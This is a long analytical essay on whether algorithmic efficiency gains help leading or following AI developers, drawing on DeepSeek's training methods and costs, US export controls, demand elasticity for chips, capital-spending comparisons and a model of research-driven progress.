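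Improvements in training data may favour followers. An experiment that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026 combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient, as measured by scores on ten fairly easy tests. The experimenters suspect that the gain from data shrinks as models grow, because a small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb nearly everything. If they are right, δ is negative for such improvements. But they trained only small models and didn't test synthetic data, which leading developers use widely.

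Scale-dependence may also result from the conditions in which researchers worked. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found techniques suited to large runs because developers were scaling up compute. If compute budgets were constant, researchers might look for and find techniques suited to small runs.

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the best evidence is the comparison between early and modern transformers, because both sides already use transformers. It suggests that the leader's effective compute advantage is about 11x, and perhaps 13x or more if the gains from mixture-of-experts designs keep growing. A university group with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute loses more, and at δ = 0.1 its disadvantage becomes 25,000x. Fogelson and colleagues note that steeper curves don't change their long-run result, so on a bounded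 benchmark even this group's score would eventually converge with the leader's if its effective compute kept growing.

### Does finding techniques take much compute?

A leader would also benefit if only developers with large clusters could discover new techniques. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each, it estimates the compute used in the experiments that the inventors reported and the speed of their hardware.

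The amounts of compute are often tiny by current standards. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on eight chips. A single H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, could perform that many operations in about 11 hours at full speed. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and nobody had to train a model to check the result. Some of these still needed many chips to test. ZeRO, a method for splitting a large model across chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

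Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made under a strict compute limit. About half would have been possible with the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with eight H100s. He concluded that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

This seems to conflict with what developers spend, since final training runs take only a small part of their research and training compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on the rest of that compute in 2024, roughly a hundred thousand times the cost of training GPT-2.

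The two findings measure different things. Barnett counted the compute reported in papers about successful ideas, so he left out failed experiments and most of the later work showing that the ideas held up at scale. He also left out techniques from developers that don't publish, and everything done after pretraining. OpenAI's spending includes generating synthetic data and rehearsing final runs, and a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips may run many experiments it could do without. OpenAI's research spending is therefore weak evidence of how much compute research needs.

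Checking an idea at scale is probably the expensive part of developing it. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also make a useful idea look bad. A laboratory that tested sparse attention only on the 50-million-parameter model would have rejected it as a waste of compute. The transformer would have been harder to miss, because it was already several times more efficient than the LSTM in the smallest runs of the MIT experiments.

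Discovering new techniques is also taking more compute. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, Barnett found that the amount grew about 2.5x a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Similarly, Josephson says a small experiment at a leading developer may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

A university can't easily do this, but a national follower can. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, more than Barnett's projection for 2028. A follower also only needs to know whether a technique works at the size it plans to train. If its models are a tenth the size of the leader's, its tests can be about a tenth the size too, and it can run as many of them as the leader for the same share of its budget. The leader's larger experiments would then mainly find techniques that help only at scales the follower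 hasn't reached, and the follower can copy those when its own runs grow. The follower's position is weaker if more experiments also speed up progress at every scale, as growth models that treat compute as an input to research assume.

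## Does a shortage of chips make a developer more efficient?

A shortage of chips affects what a developer works on, but there is little evidence that it makes the developer more efficient than rivals with plenty of chips. The main case is DeepSeek, which trained V3 on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. Its engineers got far more out of them than most outsiders expected. But some of their methods only made up for the weakened chips, and the others work just as well for companies with more chips. Efficiency has helped developers more clearly where customers want a low price or a model that runs on modest hardware.

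### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek began in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. For V3 it used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 that American companies were using, but its NVLink connections to neighbouring chips carry only 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek's network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by the company's own engineers, attributes its use of just over 2,000 to "policy and regulatory constraints".

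The engineers reduced computation mainly through a mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because each token goes to eight of 256 specialised parts, called experts, plus one that all tokens share. Training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with about 2,450 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

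DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where developers usually use 16-bit ones. This halves the memory the numbers take up and in theory doubles the speed, but rounding errors can build up. When the H800 adds up 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. The engineers therefore moved the total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In their tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version.

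DeepSeek developed a method called multi-head latent attention to save memory. A model that is writing an answer keeps a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 kilobytes per token, while DeepSeek's V3 compresses the record to 70. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 52 gigabytes for Llama and 7 for V3, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The method requires extra arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* describes as unusually heavy once a text exceeds about 5,000 tokens.

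The hardest problem was communication between chips. V3's experts sit on different chips, so almost every token has to move between chips many times. Epoch AI calculated that just delivering the tokens to their experts over the slow links between machines would have taken 11 days. All the transfers together could have taken longer than the 55-day training run. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips calculate while data are in transit. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines and used the faster links inside each machine to pass the token on. Those links were slower than an H100's, so DeepSeek avoided splitting single calculations across several chips. The chips still reached only about 23% of their theoretical speed.

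### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Pretraining took 2.664 million, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

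DeepSeek said in the same report that this sum leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. The experiments alone could have cost several times the quoted sum. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of research and training compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same range applied to DeepSeek, the compute behind V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million.

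The figure is plausible for what it covers. At six operations per parameter per token, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens come to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI thought the reported GPU-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. Even if the American agencies are right that distillation let DeepSeek understate its cost, the GPU-hour count could still be accurate, because it would not include the computing another company used for its own model.

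DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that this took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, and cost around $1 million. A later summary, *DeepSeek R1*, lists only 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. Either way, most of R1's compute went into training V3, and the total is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI's corresponding guess for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little compute for the additional training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* warns that o1 and DeepSeek's model may have used different amounts of compute for reasoning training. The tenfold saving is therefore much less certain than DeepSeek's own figures.

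### Two readings of January 2025

Many commentators took DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as proof that a chip shortage drives innovation. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* argued that DeepSeek had to replace brute force with ingenuity, and had shown that "algorithmic innovations can overcome scaling laws". By this argument, export controls defeat themselves, because they push Chinese developers to find methods that make the missing chips unnecessary. CSIS took the milder position that controls can't stop innovation, but expected them to limit how widely Chinese companies could offer their services, since answering users' questions also takes chips.

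Heim and his co-authors disagreed, partly because a leader can apply the same methods to more chips. In a RAND commentary, Lin and Heim also argued that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development, so a cheap model did not show that the controls had changed anything. American companies also keep releasing smaller, cheaper models, even though nobody restricts their chips.

They also pointed out that DeepSeek had bought its chips under looser rules. Its cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia model, predates the controls, and the United States didn't ban the H800 until October 2023. Had the stricter rules applied from the start, DeepSeek would have needed the H20, which Lin and Heim rate as 6.7 times slower than the H100. If calculating speed were the only limit, training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken about a year instead of 57 days. We can therefore learn little from V3 about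 what a developer can do under the later rules.

Heim and Huang added that learning to use fewer chips may require starting with many, because developers find efficient methods by trial and error. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 H800s, about 25 times as many as it used for V3. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips".

Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, accepted part of each reading. He thought the method behind reasoning models was fairly simple, so a talented team could find it with modest compute, and no government could stop that. But he still wanted the controls because, in his view, their purpose was to limit how many people a country can serve with AI, and they were never likely to stop one company from reaching a particular score.

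Lin and Heim argued that if less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field. This refutes the claim that scarcity is good for a developer overall, but not the claim that it makes a developer better at saving compute, because a company could be very good at that and still be behind.

### How much invention would be enough?

Suppose a shortage cuts a developer's compute to 1/k of what it would have had, and that the pressure makes its methods s times more efficient than they would otherwise have been. Its effective compute changes by a factor of

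s / k

If a shortage cuts a developer's chips by a factor of k and leads it to methods that are s times as efficient, its effective compute rises only if s is greater than k. The effect on the leader's advantage also depends on whether the leader can use the new methods. If the leader had ρ times the developer's effective compute before the shortage, afterward it has ρ·k/s times as much if it can't use the methods and ρ·k times as much if it can.

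For example, if DeepSeek would have filled its network with 16,384 chips without the controls, k is 8. If it began with a tenth of the leader's effective compute, the shortage alone would leave it with an eightieth. Methods that doubled its efficiency would raise that to a fortieth, but only until the leader adopted them. The controls would have narrowed the leader's advantage only if scarcity had made DeepSeek more than eight times as efficient, through methods of no use to anyone else.

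Few of DeepSeek's methods fit that description. Avoiding calculations that need fast links between chips does work around the H800's limits, but a workaround can at most recover the performance lost to the weaker chip, so it can't put its user ahead of someone with an H100. Limiting each token to four machines would also help on H100s, where links between machines are also slower than links within them. The mixture-of-experts design, 8-bit arithmetic and the compressed record save compute or memory on any chip. Memory is short everywhere. Zhao and colleagues cite estimates that models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%.

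It is also unclear how much the shortage contributed to the inventions. Zhao and colleagues write that they fitted each design decision to the limits of the hardware, which is good evidence that scarcity influenced the direction of their work. But several of the ideas were older. Google researchers had trained mixture-of-experts models years before, and Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, though DeepSeek was the first to use it for a large open model. DeepSeek's own ideas included compressing the record and GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning it used for R1, which takes less computation.

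Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* reports the view of sceptical specialists that supercomputer engineers and users of Google's AI chips had long done this sort of optimisation. It also calls V3 extremely good for its compute compared with similar models. Both can be true, since it is difficult to combine many known savings in one large run without a failure.

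DeepSeek can't be compared before and after the export controls, because the company was founded seven months after the first ones. Nobody knows what the same team would have done with 16,000 chips. The next best test is to compare DeepSeek with other companies. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and did much worse on benchmarks, although Meta had plenty of chips. That favours the first reading, but Llama may be a weak comparison, since it lacked several of V3's design improvements.

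DeepSeek is harder to compare with the leading American developers because they publish so little. Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek trailed them by about six months in software efficiency. If efficiency improves between 3x and 10x a year, DeepSeek needed about two to three times as much compute for the same result. Liang had estimated four times as much. Similarly, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the companies that got the most out of their compute were Nvidia and Microsoft, neither of which was short of chips. All these estimates are rough, and the last may reflect better training data more than better methods, but none of them shows that DeepSeek was ahead in efficiency.

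A shortage also makes research riskier. DeepSeek didn't have enough compute to test each technique on a full-size model, so it tried them on small models, tuned them briefly at a larger scale and then put all of them into a single run. This worked for V3. But a developer that relies on small tests will miss more of the techniques that help only in large runs.

### What DeepSeek has done since

DeepSeek kept working on the same problems. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion, which can both handle texts of a million tokens. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows quickly with length. V4 merges the stored records of neighbouring tokens, and in some layers it uses only the most relevant merged records. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations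 per token as its predecessor V3.2 and 10% as much memory for these records, even though it uses more parameters for each token.

Brendan Burke, the Futurum analyst, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers found more efficient forms of attention because they had less compute, while American developers at first "just" used more compute on an inefficient technique. DeepSeek's record fits his claim about Chinese developers, but his claim about American ones is hard to check because American companies don't disclose how their current models handle attention.

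DeepSeek has also used methods that others developed, including the Muon optimizer, with which it trained V4. It has put much of the compute it saved into training bigger models. By the same rule of thumb, V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens imply about 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, three times as much as V3. DeepSeek would have less reason to scale up like this if it had found a substitute for compute.

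DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the best American models on standard reasoning benchmarks, while AISI found a lag of more than seven months on long simulated cyberattacks. After a year and a half of further inventions, DeepSeek was still months behind the American leaders. Staying that close with far less compute is an achievement, but distillation and published research may account for part of it.

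The latest model in the series, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), compresses the stored record further. DeepSeek says the aim is to make AI agents cheaper to run on long tasks.

### Training on Huawei chips

A developer can also respond to a shortage by switching to other chips. China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei's Ascend series. In early 2025 Lin and Heim thought the series was uncompetitive because the Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times better than the first Ascend 910, while leading chipmakers were tripling performance with each generation. They said DeepSeek relied on Nvidia for V3 because Chinese chips fell short in quantity, quality and software.

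DeepSeek's designs make weaker chips more useful for running models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a study of running DeepSeek's models on a large Huawei system, reports that latent attention shrinks the record a model stores of the text it has processed by up to 93%. This reduces the demand on a chip's memory because there is less data to store and move.

Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but struggle with training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a team led by Huawei, not DeepSeek itself, post-trained the model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen government. This is a modest test of training because the model had already been pretrained. Post-training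 took 0.2% of the GPU-hours for DeepSeek's V3, though reasoning models need much more.

The harder test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to a Chinese newspaper that cited industry sources, so it remains unconfirmed. DeepSeek would lose some of its earlier savings in the switch, because it wrote parts of V3's communication software in a low-level language for Nvidia chips, and its 8-bit method corrects a weakness specific to the H800. Engineers would have to redo such work for Huawei's hardware.

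### When efficiency is the prize

A follower doesn't need the best model, or better algorithms, to win customers who care about cost. When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much, for similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI thinks most of the difference came from profit margins, because DeepSeek was selling close to cost and OpenAI was not. The price gap is therefore poor evidence of better algorithms, and OpenAI could have closed much of it by charging less.

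In his essay on developers with little compute, Anson Ho of Epoch AI suggests that Chinese companies may be aiming for a different balance of capability and price, and not running the same race as the American leaders. Business data give this some support. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost. If all tasks cost the same, a business that sent those 75% to a Chinese model and the rest to an American one would spend 40% of what it would spend using only the American model. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the business can't always tell in advance which tasks are hard. The figures are also limited to Larridin's own customers.

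Modest hardware is another case. According to Zhao and colleagues, the full V3 can run on a server costing about $10,000 with a consumer graphics card, at almost 20 tokens a second for a single user. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs run on a good laptop. An organisation that can't send its data to an outside company, or has no reliable connection, can't use a leader's data centres, so it needs the best model that fits its own machines. A leader can compete here too by distilling its best model into a small one, but it has to be willing to release the parameters.

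A company that wants to serve millions of people itself can still be short of chips even if each answer costs little. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies use 60% to 80% of their compute to run models for users. That seems high for OpenAI, since Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 imply about a quarter, but even a quarter is a lot for a company with few chips. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, other companies can run the models on their own chips. DeepSeek gains users without needing chips to serve them, though most of the revenue goes to whoever owns the hardware.

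## Do efficiency gains make leaders buy more chips?

Most of the earlier calculations held the compute ratio ρ fixed, but efficiency gains may change it by changing how many chips developers buy. If each chip does more useful work, a developer may want more chips, or it may meet its needs with fewer. A leader that buys more widens its lead over a follower that can't. The largest American companies plan to spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2024, which is consistent with efficiency gains increasing demand for chips. But their spending would probably have risen anyway, and nobody has measured how much of the increase came from efficiency.

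### The rebound argument

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption, because they made coal attractive for new uses. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it outweighs the saving. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning models and argues that demand has no natural limit as long as more compute gives better answers.

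Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, invoked the paradox after DeepSeek's releases in early 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argued by analogy that if Henry Ford had found a way to make his cars go ten times farther on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable.

Cars are an awkward example, though. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* notes that better fuel economy has tended to cut drivers' costs without raising total fuel use, while efficiency in water markets has often increased consumption. Epoch AI expects compute spending to rise, but it rejects the Jevons paradox as a general law. Whether total use rises depends on how strongly buyers respond when something gets cheaper.

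### When spending rises and when it falls

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is 1.5, a price cut of 1% raises the quantity people buy by about 1.5%. An efficiency gain of A cuts the price of effective compute by a factor of A, even if chips cost the same as before. Buyers then want A^ε times as much effective compute. Each chip now provides A times as much, so the number of chips they buy, and their spending, changes by a factor of

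A^ε / A = A^(ε−1)

When algorithms become more efficient, a developer spends more on chips if its elasticity of demand for effective compute (ε) is above 1, and less if ε is below 1. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on chips and efficiency improves 3x. With ε = 1.5, it wants 5.2 times as much effective compute and spends $173 million. With ε = 0.5, it wants 1.7 times as much and spends $58 million.

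For an AI developer, ε depends on how revenue grows with effective compute, assuming the developer buys chips until the last dollar spent brings in one dollar of revenue.

| How revenue grows with effective compute E | ε | Spending after a 3x gain (from $100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches a maximum, with the shortfall shrinking as 1/E | 0.5 | $58 million |
| As log E | 1 | $100 million |
| As the cube root of E | 1.5 | $173 million |

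If revenue is proportional to capability on Amodei's logarithmic scale, a shared efficiency gain leaves spending unchanged. Spending rises only if each step in capability earns more than the one before, as Altman claimed. If the product is near a ceiling, the developer spends less. Epoch AI's article similarly argues that spending on compute would fall if AI stalled at the level of existing chatbots, and rise if further progress let AI do much of the work people do now.

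If the leader and the follower respond in the same way, both multiply their chips by A^(ε−1) and ρ doesn't change. But suppose the follower can't change the number of chips it has. After the gain, the ratio is

ρ·A^(ε−1)

where ε is the leader's elasticity. A tenfold ratio and a 3x gain then give 17x if ε is 1.5 and 5.8x if it is 0.5. On Amodei's scale, the leader's advantage goes from 20 points to about 25 or 15.

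### Estimates of the elasticity

The closest measurements come from cloud computing. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites a demand elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud customers in 2013. More recent studies give 0.63 to 0.94 for most groups of rented machines, and about 0.5 in another setting. At 1.2, a 3x efficiency gain would raise spending by about 25%, and at 0.5 it would cut spending by 42%. None of these figures is specific to AI compute, and a company renting servers for its existing software faces a different decision from a developer choosing how large a model to train.

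Some researchers assume the elasticity is low. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a study of AI's future energy use, sets it between 0.2 and 0.7 because compute is a small part of the value of AI services and its price does little to limit their use.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, expect a much stronger response. In their model, cheaper tokens lead companies to redesign their AI agents to reason longer, keep more text in memory and use more tools. Each task then takes more compute, and total spending rises. This result depends on their assumptions about how companies redesign agents. Their simulation uses the same mechanisms, so it isn't independent evidence.

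The elasticity can also change as a market matures. The cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, and spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000. After the dot-com crash that share declined, to about 0.6% when Epoch AI wrote, even though computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that people had already bought most of the computers and phones they had a use for. It thinks AI could avoid this saturation by replacing workers. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, so compute's share of the economy could then grow a hundredfold. This would require AI systems far more capable than those of early 2025.

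The effect also depends on the type of efficiency gain. Distillation gives the leader little reason to train a larger model. According to Epoch AI, the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 do give the leader a reason, because they should improve even the largest training runs.

### Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek

Investors at first bet on lower spending. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. NBC DFW put that day's loss in market value at close to $600 billion, the largest ever for a US company. If developers could train and run a leading model for a small fraction of the expected cost, analysts' forecasts of chip sales looked too high. In the terms used above, investors acted as if ε were below 1.

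Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, compares Nvidia's fall after R1 with its fall in July 2026, when Moonshot released K3. Both models came close to the best American ones. But K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, about seven times as much as R1, and Moonshot didn't claim that its training was unusually cheap. American shares overall fell 1.5% both times, while Nvidia fell 17% after R1 and 4.6% after K3. That is what one would expect if the claims about cost had caused most of Nvidia's fall in 2025. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, doesn't claim that they did, because both periods included other major news.

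Demand for AI chips did not decline over the next 18 months. Use of open-weight models rose sharply, and use of closed models also grew. Investors may have underestimated ε, or they may have estimated it correctly but underestimated how fast demand would grow for other reasons.

### What leaders and followers spent

The usual measure of the leaders' purchases is the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which covers data centres and the chips in them. Tom's Hardware put the four companies' 2025 total at $410 billion and their plans for 2026 at about $725 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. He expects about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry slows its own progress.

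The best source for China is *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026 by Rhodium Group, an American research firm. Rhodium examined 13 companies and expects spending on AI infrastructure to double this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). That is 15% to 20% of the American level. The table's figures for earlier years are calculated from Rhodium's growth rates and 2026 exchange rate, and from Fitzgerald's comparison with 2024.

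| Year | Four American companies | Chinese companies (Rhodium) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | about $51 billion | 4.9 |
| 2025 | $410 billion | about $68 billion | 6.0 |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion | $139 billion | 5.3 |

The ratio rose in the year after DeepSeek's releases, as the rebound argument predicts if followers can't buy more chips, but then fell by more than half of that increase. The absolute difference kept growing, from about $200 billion to almost $600 billion. Comparisons over short periods can mislead. 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, gives figures from the investment bank Jefferies for the main cloud companies in each country. Chinese spending grew faster than American spending in the second quarter of 2026, by 105% against 88%, but more slowly over the four quarters ending then, by 30% against 76%.

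The ratio also depends on which spending is counted. A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, found that China's large technology companies would spend about an eighth as much as America's in 2026. When the team added other companies and the cost of training and running models, China's total came to $220 billion, about a quarter of America's $840 billion, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). The wider count may include some chips twice, once when a cloud company buys them and again when a developer rents them. If these were compute ratios and effective compute grew 12x a year, China would lag by ten months at an eighth and by just under seven months at a quarter.

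But neither is a compute ratio. IFP estimates that the top American developers have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. This suggests that Chinese companies get less computation for their money, although IFP counted different companies.

### Other reasons for the increase

Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. This contradicts the claim that efficiency gains always reduce total spending, but it doesn't show that they increased it.

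Capital spending by the four American companies is set to rise by about 77% in 2026, but that increase doesn't show whether efficiency gains raise or lower spending. If efficiency improves 3x in the same year and ε is 1.5, efficiency alone would raise spending by 73%, nearly the whole increase. With ε at 0.5, the same improvement would cut spending by 42%, and demand would have to triple for other reasons to produce the 77% rise.

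One of many such reasons is what Zhang and Zhang call the Red Queen effect: a model loses value when rivals improve theirs, so each company has to keep investing to hold its position. Another is rising prices. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) attributes some of that increase to the rising cost of memory, so part of the extra money buys no extra compute. The American totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

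Meta comes closest to linking efficiency and spending directly. It told investors that it expects Muse, its AI model, to become over ten times more cost-efficient within a year, and that this will make Muse profitable once its revenue has grown. It also raised its 2026 spending plan from $115–135 billion in January to $135–145 billion in October. Expected efficiency gains seem to have made Meta more willing to invest, but Meta also has reason to predict such gains because they help it defend a large budget.

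However high ε is, a leader can only buy as many chips as its cash flow and investors will fund. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, what remains after running costs and investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that they lost $900 billion in market value in one day in October after announcing their results, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares.

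### Followers short of chips, money or both

A follower that has money but can't get more chips can't respond to an efficiency gain by buying them, even if it would be profitable. Tencent was in this position in 2025, when its capital spending fell because, according to Rhodium, it had difficulty obtaining AI chips. In 2026 Chinese factories produced more chips and access to Nvidia's H200 seemed to ease. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than the 79 billion it spent in all of 2025, so it had evidently wanted more chips than it could get.

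In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* cites a Reuters report that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, which are struggling to meet demand. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term data-centre target, and therefore its investment plan, according to the German article *China-Chips statt NVIDIA*. A chip shortage can therefore reduce a follower's spending while the leader's keeps rising.

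A shortage of chips also costs a follower revenue. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing K3 because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay. Efficiency gains are very valuable to a company in this position because they let it serve more customers on the same chips and spend the extra income on whatever hardware it can find.

Looser export rules don't help a follower that can't pay for chips, but cheaper chips do. When leaders' purchases push up the price of chips and memory, that follower's fixed budget buys less.

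DeepSeek now seems short of both chips and money. Before R1's release, Liang had said that the company's problem was chips, never money. In November 2026, *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quoted him as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". In 2025, private investment in AI was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, expects finance to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run.

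But the supply of money can change quickly. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國* in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網. The 2026 total is roughly half of what OpenAI alone has committed to compute for that year. By November, shares in MiniMax and Zhipu had fallen to about a tenth of their peak, which makes it much harder for either company to raise as much again.

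## What if compute itself produces the efficiency gains?

If a developer's own compute produces its efficiency gains, the leader gets better algorithms as well as more chips, so its overall lead is larger than its lead in compute. In a simple model where developers learn nothing from each other, a tenfold lead in compute becomes a hundredfold lead in effective compute. Copying removes much of the extra lead if techniques spread within months. The lead could become far larger if AI models did most of the research, because the developer with the most compute could then run the most AI researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI is rapidly taking over parts of their research, but Epoch AI's independent tests had not shown progress speeding up by August 2026.

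### Research effort as the source of progress

Most of the earlier calculations treated progress as exogenous, meaning that efficiency gains arrive for everyone whatever any one developer does. Both sides then multiply their compute by the same A, and the ratio stays at ρ. Progress is endogenous if a developer's gains depend on its own research effort. Economists often describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Tadepalli applies it to AI, and without its constant it reads

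g_A = R^λ·A^(−β)

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A, and R is research effort. λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when a developer doubles its cumulative research.

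If research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually does too. R^λ and A^β must then grow at the same rate to keep g_A constant, so A is proportional to R^r. With r = 1 and effort tripling every year, efficiency also triples every year.

Suppose that the compute of both developers grows at the same rate, that they share no techniques, and that research effort is proportional to compute. The leader then has ρ times the follower's effort and ρ^r times its efficiency, so

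E_L / E_F = ρ·ρ^r = ρ^(1+r)

At r = 1, a tenfold lead in compute becomes a hundredfold lead in effective compute. On Amodei's scale, this raises the lead from 20 points to 40.

The lead grows faster if AI models do the research. A developer's research effort then depends on how many copies it can run and how efficient they are, so R is proportional to A·C. Substituting this into A = R^r gives

A = (A·C)^r, and therefore A·C = C^(1/(1−r))

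so the ratio of effective compute is ρ^(1/(1−r)), as long as r is below 1.

| Returns to research (r) | Tenfold compute lead, effort proportional to compute | Tenfold compute lead, AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 63 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 158 | No limit |

The figure of 100,000 is not a forecast, because at r = 0.8 efficiency in the model improves 256x a year whenever compute grows 4x a year, far faster than any rate researchers have measured.

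These ratios also take years to reach. Suppose two developers have the same algorithms today and then stop learning from each other. The leader has ten times the research compute, each triples its compute every year, and λ and β are both 0.6. The leader's effective compute is 10 times the follower's at the start, 21 times after one year, 38 times after two and 84 times after five.

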